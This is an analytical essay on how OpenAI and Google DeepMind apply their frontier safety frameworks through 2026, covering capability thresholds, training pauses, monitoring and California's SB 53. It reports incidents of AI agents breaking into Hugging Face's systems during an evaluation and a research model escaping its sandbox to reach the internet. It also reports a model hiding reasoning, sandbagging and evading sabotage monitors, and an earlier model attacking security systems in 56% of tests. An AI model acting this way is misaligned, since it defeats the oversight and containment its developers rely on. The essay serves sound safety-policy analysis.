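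In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz liked the separate limits for release and further training. He also warned that no team of testers, however skilled, can find everything that internet users will find after release, so a company should allow for this when it sets its thresholds. The ratings involved plenty of judgement, but once OpenAI had settled on a rating, the decision followed from it.

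### What the April 2025 version changed

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Remaining risk must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
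| Further development | Remaining risk must be high or lower | Critical models need such safeguards during development too |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company had dropped the two lower levels because they played no part in its work. OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company still had rules against using its products for political campaigning, but a model's skill at persuasion could no longer delay a release under the framework.

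The new release rule was the most important change. Previously, OpenAI could release a model that was dangerous without safeguards if the model got a medium rating when retested with safeguards on. OpenAI called this a "flawed approach" when it changed the rule. That seems right, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test made of them, and its score shows little about what a patient attacker could get out of it. OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately, then decides whether they are sufficient together, and it can release a High model to the public on that basis. The new method probably tests safeguards better, but it gives outsiders no rating to compare with a fixed limit.

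The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI may ask outside experts for opinions, but the framework doesn't require it to.

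OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

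These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's escape clause at the time, which could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold. But the least careful developer still has a lot of influence over how low OpenAI's safeguards can go. If OpenAI's safeguards rate ten on some scale and a reckless rival's rate three, OpenAI could go down to four, provided it judged the added risk to be small.

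OpenAI didn't invoke the clause for Astra and instead justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards. But rivals can also influence its decisions less visibly. The advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight it gives that risk. Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, in June 2026, so the group had at least one rival release to consider.

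### The Critical level and its missing standard

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can use tools to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

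OpenAI had to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also needed safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

The framework contains no standard for Critical models. An appendix lists security practices and example safeguards for High models, but for Critical ones OpenAI wrote only that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Anthropic had made a similar promise about its level 4. OpenAI's version is weaker because it is only an expectation, but stronger because the company must stop if the standard isn't ready.

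For the High level, OpenAI set the standard before it needed it. It published the appendix in April 2025 and announced that June that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. In February 2026 it first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, and the release led to a complaint that the company hadn't followed its own framework. For the Critical level, OpenAI had almost sixteen months between publishing the framework and needing the standard. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but this explained how its existing practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

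The same gap exists for AI that improves itself. A model can count as Critical in that area by making a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This threshold is much higher than Anthropic's doubling. It would also be met late, since three months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to fifteen months of progress. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and offers an alternative, a superhuman AI research scientist, that could give an earlier signal. Here too, the company must halt development until it has specified a standard.

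### 7 August: Critical "cannot be ruled out"

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The threshold was the part of this decision that OpenAI had written beforehand, and OpenAI didn't change either condition. It also chose caution when it was unsure. The framework has no early alert threshold like Google DeepMind's and doesn't require developers to treat a model as dangerous until they can show otherwise, so OpenAI could have kept testing without announcing anything. The framework does call for "indicative thresholds", test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. OpenAI published no such scores that day, so readers couldn't tell which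 result had alarmed it.

OpenAI's response was milder than the halt described in its framework. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and better protection for the model's weights. Other work continued, and OpenAI started monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

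"Slow" is weaker than "halt". OpenAI's best defence is that it had not determined that Astra was Critical, so the duty to halt did not yet apply. On that reading, a company can avoid the halt by working on the safeguards first and confirming the rating afterwards. The framework allows this, because under it OpenAI should start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The framework also calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model *forecast* to reach Critical, and the August measures fit that rule fairly well.

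Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks, and noted that Anthropic had withdrawn its broader pause commitment in February. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

### 18 August: a training pause and a promised rewrite

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was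 a significant share of the work on Astra.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any of its development over safety concerns. No threshold triggered the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but it later said that it had paused after the incident to harden its training systems. OpenAI had written its framework mainly around what a model can do, and the incident exposed a weakness in how the company ran and monitored its models.

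During the pause, OpenAI wrote new rules that required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, more barriers between risky work and the internet, and continuous simulated attacks on its own systems. Work involving Astra had to meet the strictest version of these requirements. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority for the new environments.

It also described a new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

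This is a better decision rule than anything in the framework about Critical models. It has a deadline, it names the people responsible, and it makes stopping the default when they are unsure. Its weakness is that the company decides which models to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the monitoring was not running on the model in the July incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do. When safeguards depend on an estimate of ability, an underestimate removes them from the models that most need them. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

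Constantin says monitoring takes "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI's narrower estimate is that it takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, with large differences between kinds of work. That is still a large expense for a company to take on voluntarily.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it did so because models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current document and covers training as well as release. This is a sound reason for a rewrite, but the timing is unfortunate because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it announced the update eleven days after finding that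 one might have.

In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but Altman did not say so in the quoted passage. Axios also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had said four days earlier that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page Risk Report.

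It became less clear that week who would judge the new safeguards. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, the advisory group and the chief executive have the formal authority to judge the safeguards, but they depend on the people who run the tests.

### 1 September: Critical confirmed

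In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It gave three main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, in a component that web browsers use to run code. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less text, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
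- In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks.

OpenAI was right to check for possible contamination with a second test, even though building a new test after seeing a worrying score is normally a reason for suspicion. If Astra had only been recalling published attacks, it should have done worse on newer flaws, and OpenAI would have had grounds to lower the rating. The result did not support that explanation, so OpenAI did not have that reason to lower the rating.

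The evidence does not exactly match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" systems and to flaws of every severity, because OpenAI described successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have spent months disputing what counts as "many", but it didn't. This is the clearest case so far of a developer applying its highest published threshold to a model it wanted to sell.

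It was less strict with itself about safeguards. In the same post in which it confirmed the rating, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release. It set two requirements for a Critical model. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using it for serious attacks, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI had had similar goals for High models since 2025. The new part was how much protection a Critical model needs, and the post has no figure for that, only results:

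| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses disallowed cyber requests that use jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack surrounding security systems when a task is too hard | 56% of tests | No attempts |

These are large improvements. The share of jailbreak requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would have a 36% chance of getting at least one past the refusals (1 − 0.915^5). Whether 8.5% is low enough depends on the other defences, which include classifiers that block misuse and OpenAI's later searches for abusive accounts. But OpenAI could have said in early August what refusal rate it would accept, and readers could then have compared 91.5% with that number.

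OpenAI modelled the other test on the July incident, using the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and placing tempting targets nearby. It ran the test without the safeguards that protect its public products, so the figures describe the models' own tendencies. A result of zero is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the number of tests. If a model made no attempts in 100 tests, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Developers can also train a model to avoid the kind of mistake that caused the last incident without making it safe in unfamiliar situations.

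On 28 August, four days before this announcement, OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 18 August it had said that it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead, without saying how much. OpenAI wrote the requirements, decided that it had met them and resumed the run within a few weeks. It then confirmed that the current model was at the level where the framework calls for a halt.

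The safeguards may still have been adequate. Karnofsky's argument about Anthropic's policy applies here too, since a standard written in 2025 might have covered the wrong things. But the people who wrote the Critical standard knew which safeguards they could have ready by September. OpenAI could have published the standard on 7 or 18 August and asked somebody else to judge whether Astra met it.

### 3 September: the release

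OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It was confident that the safeguards were sufficient, as the 2025 rule required. The 2023 rule would have required it to reduce the measured risk from critical to medium first.

OpenAI left the most advanced cyber functions out of the public version and gave them to a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses. The safeguards could also interrupt ordinary work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks when it could have used the needs of defenders to argue for wider access.

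The safeguards include monitoring that relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

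OpenAI responds that these failures occurred mostly when testers instructed the model to hide something, and that Astra was otherwise better behaved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This comparison is less convincing because Astra is harder to monitor. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and they caught 40, Astra would have half as many flags with only a fifth less misbehaviour. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including the tests with tempting targets, and it found no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, one of the main safeguards for OpenAI's first Critical model had become less reliable, and nobody had decided beforehand how large a decline would be unacceptable.

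The company deserves credit for publishing this on the day of the release, in a short list of the most important things to know about it.

### The pause of September and October

Just over two weeks later, OpenAI paused again. On 20 September an internal research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. This pause was broader than the one in August. OpenAI would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial testing. It would not continue training the model involved, and planned to train a better-aligned replacement from scratch.

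These conditions are more useful than those for the August pause because OpenAI stated them while the work was stopped. But the company didn't say what result in the adversarial testing would keep the pause in force, and it again judged its own fixes.

The incident was also an early test of the monitoring rule from 18 August. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the teams took about five times as long as it allowed. The rule was good, but OpenAI had not made sure that the automatic shutdown worked or that people would step in if it failed.

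The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reported that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This deals with the slow shutdown, but a person or an automatic rule must still give the order.

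### Safety cases

During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

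A safety case could fill the gap that the Astra decision exposed. Before continuing the run, the developer would have to state what it thinks could go wrong, why its safeguards would prevent this, and what evidence supports each step. A safety case would also suit a new kind of model better than a fixed list of tests would. But a developer can write a persuasive argument for almost any decision it has already made, so a safety case works best when someone decides beforehand what it must show, and when a reader who doesn't benefit from the answer can reject it.

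OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't reached that point. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they can't yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. In the November document, it described safety cases as part of its process and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The July and September incidents both happened inside the company, so the review before staff use is an improvement on the April 2025 framework, under which most testing came shortly before a release.

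### Shared thresholds

OpenAI also began to argue that companies shouldn't set these limits alone. In September it called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and promised to work on them with other developers whether or not governments helped. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that on 22 November Pachocki urged rivals to adopt perplexity as a common measure of ability and to agree on limits based on it.

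Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. As a basis for a threshold, perplexity has a big advantage over phrases like "many hardened systems", because two people who run the same model on the same text should get the same number. It also changes smoothly as models improve, so a developer can tell when a model is getting close to a limit.

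But perplexity is a poor measure of what a model can do after reinforcement learning and with tools, the conditions under which OpenAI tested Astra. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more dangerous through later training. OpenAI plans to use other tests alongside perplexity, which would help with this problem. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

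Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a fuller proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, which would loosen as confidence in safety grows. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. They argue that a company that holds back alone falls behind its competitors. Anthropic made a similar argument when it gave up its pause commitment.

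OpenAI can make that argument more credibly than it could have a year earlier, since it had just paused twice to its own disadvantage. Yet the proposal has the same gap as the framework. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis, points out that OpenAI specified neither the first limit nor the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitoring check. It is also unclear who would review that evidence and who could order a pause. Monitoring is a good thing to check, but less than three months earlier OpenAI had released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Without a pass mark, nobody can say whether Astra would have met the standard OpenAI now recommends to everyone.

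Competition law may also be an obstacle. TechSpot reports that Altman's earlier support for the Anthropic chief executive's call to slow development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

### The rewritten framework

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for its training practices, and on 10 November its *Safety* news page listed no rewritten version among its recent items. The November documents describe new practices and proposals but do not replace the April 2025 text.

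One advantage of the delay is that OpenAI judged Astra against thresholds it had not changed. But the delay also left the company's standard for Critical models scattered across several announcements. OpenAI can revise these without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which a change to the framework requires. OpenAI now knows roughly what its safeguards can achieve and has at least one Critical model on the market, so it can no longer write that standard without knowing which result it would favour.

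## Google DeepMind's early alert thresholds

When OpenAI found that Astra might be a Critical model, it had not yet written the standard for such a model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, tries to avoid this problem by setting an alert threshold below the critical level, which a model should reach while there is still time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity in spring 2025, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each time, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. It published scores for 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, but neither its framework nor the text of its reports on those models gives the score that triggers the alert.

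### Critical levels and alerts

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, for example through a cyberattack. The level is the minimum capability a model would need to lead to that harm if nobody took precautions.

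Google also promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to notice a model approaching a critical level. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, gives these tests an "alert threshold". A model that crosses it may reach the critical level before Google next runs the tests.

A model at a critical level for misuse needs a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before general release. An alert has milder consequences. Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, brings in experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan. Under version 2.0, the plan could include pausing release or further development until Google had adequate safeguards.

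### Why a margin helps

Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 points on some test, new models gain 3 points a month, and the company tests every four months. If today's model scores 79, the company could have a model at 91 before it tests again. The company has to set the alert at least 12 points below the critical level to get a warning before a model reaches it.

Scores are also noisy. If they scatter around a model's true ability with a standard deviation of 4 points, a model can easily be 6 or 7 points better than it looks. Write *g* for the monthly gain, *T* for the months between tests and σ for the standard deviation. To be about 95% sure of catching a model in time, the company needs a margin of at least

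*gT* + 1.64σ.

The necessary margin is 12 + 6.6, or about 19 points, so the alert should be set at 61. If the rate of progress doubles, the margin must grow to about 31 points, and an alert at 61 may come too late. Google therefore allows itself to test more often or adjust the alert when progress speeds up, and it runs extra tests after an exceptional jump in ability.

A wide margin produces more false alarms. If every new model sets off the alert and nothing bad follows, people may stop taking it seriously.

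### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, a few days after Google introduced its own. They agreed to publish their thresholds by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR noted in an early comparison that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already had detailed policies. Google published version 2.0 of its framework six days before the Paris summit opened. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Naver had also published theirs by the end of the summit, while xAI had only a draft.

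The other six signatories were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. None of them is among the twelve companies whose published policies METR compared in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The remaining two of the twelve, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the original sixteen signatories. The promise was voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

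Google met the deadline, but it described its thresholds only in words. For cybersecurity, a model would reach one critical level if it could "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and cut their cost at least tenfold, compared with what attackers could do with 2024 AI tools. Google did not say which test result would count as a tenfold cut, or how far below the critical level it had set the alert.

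### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in late March 2025, seven weeks after it published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw the missing report as a breach of promises the company had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

A week later, Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, with the next due once the 2.5 series was generally available. It would publish separate reports on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, with one "coming soon". The seven-page card had no results from the framework's tests.

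Google could presumably have published at least a summary of the framework's test results for the March version, since it wrote in the card that it had run the tests before release. It had labelled that version experimental, and developers change such versions so often that a full report on each would soon be out of date. But people could already use the model, and its risks didn't depend on the label.

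An updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had made the results public by 9 May, including the cybersecurity alert. By then, people had been using the model for perhaps six weeks without knowing that it had triggered a warning. Because of the delay, nobody outside Google could check whether the company had chosen the alert threshold before it saw the scores.

### The cybersecurity alert

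Google tested the model on a new set of hacking challenges from an outside vendor. In each one, the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The challenges cover four skills: finding information about a target, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. Google rated the easy ones as suitable for a college student, the medium ones for a graduate student, and the hard ones for an experienced professional.

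| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 |

The March version had already passed the alert threshold. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. Its response plan was to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. As planned, it repeated some of the challenges with the May version, which performed about the same.

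Google argued that the model was below the critical level because it still failed most of the hard challenges, the ones closest to real attacks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report that followed in the summer, reported that the model solved half of them. Google then wrote that the model struggled with "many" of these challenges, where it had earlier written "most".

The argument is reasonable for a threshold based on a tenfold cost reduction. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $200,000 goes on a stage where the model is no help. Even if the model made everything else free, the attack would still cost $200,000, which is only a fivefold reduction. A model with one serious weakness can therefore be well short of the threshold. But Google published no estimate of how much 2.5 Pro would reduce the cost.

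The scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets, because Google counts a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds. A model with a 2% chance per attempt solves a challenge about 18% of the time in 10 attempts (1 − 0.98^10) and about 78% of the time in 75. Google gave its Gemini 2.0 models 10 to 30 attempts, but when it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, it gave 2.5 Pro 100 attempts and 3 Pro 75. It also let Gemini 3 Pro work for longer and search the web. Google acknowledged that these differences make the comparison less exact. Allowing many attempts is the cautious choice, since a real attacker can also keep trying, but even a published threshold of "four hard challenges" would be incomplete without the number of attempts.

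The alert for automated AI research raises a similar problem. On a set of research engineering tasks, the best runs of 2.5 Pro scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. In the technical report, Google explained that this was still below the alert, which it had set above human performance because such short, self-contained tasks are especially easy for AI. That reasoning may well be right, but in May Google had based its conclusion on the model doing far worse than human experts. Readers didn't learn that the alert was above human level until they also learned that the model's best runs were close to it.

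### New definitions in September 2025

On 22 September, two months before it reported on Gemini 3 Pro, Google published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The critical level for help with cyberattacks no longer mentioned a tenfold reduction in cost. A model now reached that level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google also dropped the sentence about putting release or development on hold, and a separate level for models that could drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, for example through full automation.

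Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest measures. Expected harm is closer than cost to what people care about, since making a harmless attack ten times cheaper hardly matters, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Two experts could compare their estimates of an attack's cost with and without AI. To estimate expected harm, they would also need to agree on how often people would attempt the attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage would count as severe.

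The change visibly affected the biological and chemical weapons threshold. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and Google at first couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Further analysis persuaded Google that it hadn't. OpenAI later faced the same kind of uncertainty with Astra. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the new framework.

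Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting, so it probably fell below the alert threshold because Google had changed what it measured. Google acknowledged the change, writing that the new framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". By then Google also had better evidence, including early results from an independent laboratory trial with novices. It kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, which greatly reduces the practical consequences of moving the threshold. But Google published neither the old threshold nor the new one, so readers can't tell how far it moved.

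### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder test

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. It found an unintended shortcut on two of those 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted both. Google could no longer argue that the model failed most of the hard challenges.

Instead it relied on a new set of 13, each of which simulates a whole multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google said it had commissioned the new set because it expected the old one to become too easy, which is what a company should do after an alert. But it had not published what score on the new set would mean the model had reached the critical level, and it described the results as preliminary.

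A model that scores zero out of 13 might still be able to complete some attacks. If the challenges were a random sample of possible attacks, a model that could complete a fifth of all such attacks would have about a 5% chance of failing all 13 (0.8^13).

A bigger problem is that the critical level concerns help for human attackers, while the new test measures what the model can do alone. Google made this distinction in the May model card, where it wrote that poor results on its older hacking tests could rule out full automation but not uplift, because the model might still speed people up on parts of an attack the tests didn't cover. The new set covers more kinds of attack, but the same reasoning applies. A model that gets through six stages and fails at the seventh scores zero, even though it could save a skilled attacker a lot of work.

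Google had also studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts to estimate what each stage cost and how much of it AI could take over. Outside testers found that the model still had more trouble with hard tasks. Google's experts weighed all this and decided that the model was below the critical level. They may be right, but they did not publish the estimate of harm that decided the matter, so readers have to trust their judgement.

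Google also retired its older hacking tests with this model because they added little information. Two of the three had become too easy, but 2.5 Pro had solved only 1 of the 13 challenges in the third, so a large jump on that test would have been informative.

### Permission to move the alert

Gemini 3.1 Pro, like its predecessor, reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents.

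Since version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, Google can raise an alert threshold because a model has crossed it. If a model sets off an alert but its risks remain acceptable and it is still far from the critical level, the response plan "may include updating the alert threshold". Earlier versions let Google adjust the threshold if progress was too fast for its safety margin, which would normally mean lowering it.

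This permission has a legitimate use. If the alert in the earlier example were set at 30 points rather than 61, it would go off years too early and the company would learn nothing from it. Google has at least written the permission down in advance, with conditions. But it would still be revising the alert after seeing results, and its own staff would decide whether the model was far enough from a critical level that has no published score. Google's list of changes includes "more detail on our risk management process" but not this permission.

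The glossary in version 3.1 describes alerts as "marginally earlier" than critical levels, while the 2025 model card described them as "significantly below" those levels. Google may have narrowed the margin or just chosen its words less carefully, and outsiders can't tell which without numbers. Publishing the numerical alert thresholds would settle the question, and it would reveal little of use to an attacker because Google already publishes the scores.

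Version 3.1 was stricter in other ways. Google raised the recommended security for models at the critical level in cybersecurity to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and considers whether the model deliberately underperformed in those tests.

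The October report also covers the Fairwind Program, which gives trusted users special access. Later that month Google used the program for a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, and Google limited access to vetted defenders for the time being. This restriction is a much stronger precaution than the extra testing and faster work on safeguards that followed the first alert. However, no version of the framework sets a score at which Google must restrict a model this way, so the company can decide differently for the next one.

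## Published criteria with legal force: the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow whatever safety framework they publish, though no law sets the score at which Google must restrict a model. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law. The dispute centered on one line in a table.

### What SB 53 requires

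California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Since the start of 2026, a company that ignores its own framework risks penalties that could run into millions of dollars, whereas before it risked little more than its reputation. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

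The company still chooses its own criteria. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, explains that a framework must set thresholds for abilities that could pose catastrophic risk, assign responsibility for decisions, and state what would trigger an update. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including that the model gets around oversight.

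SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". DLA Piper (2025), which quotes this provision, notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". The company can act on the new text before it publishes the justification, so it could weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. SB 53 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to narrow its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

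The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they are liable for breaking a commitment but not for leaving one out. OpenAI's framework may already have exposed it to little liability. Three months before SB 53 took effect, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the document didn't commit the company to any particular safeguards. The line at issue in the February complaint was firmer than most of the framework.

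### The disputed line

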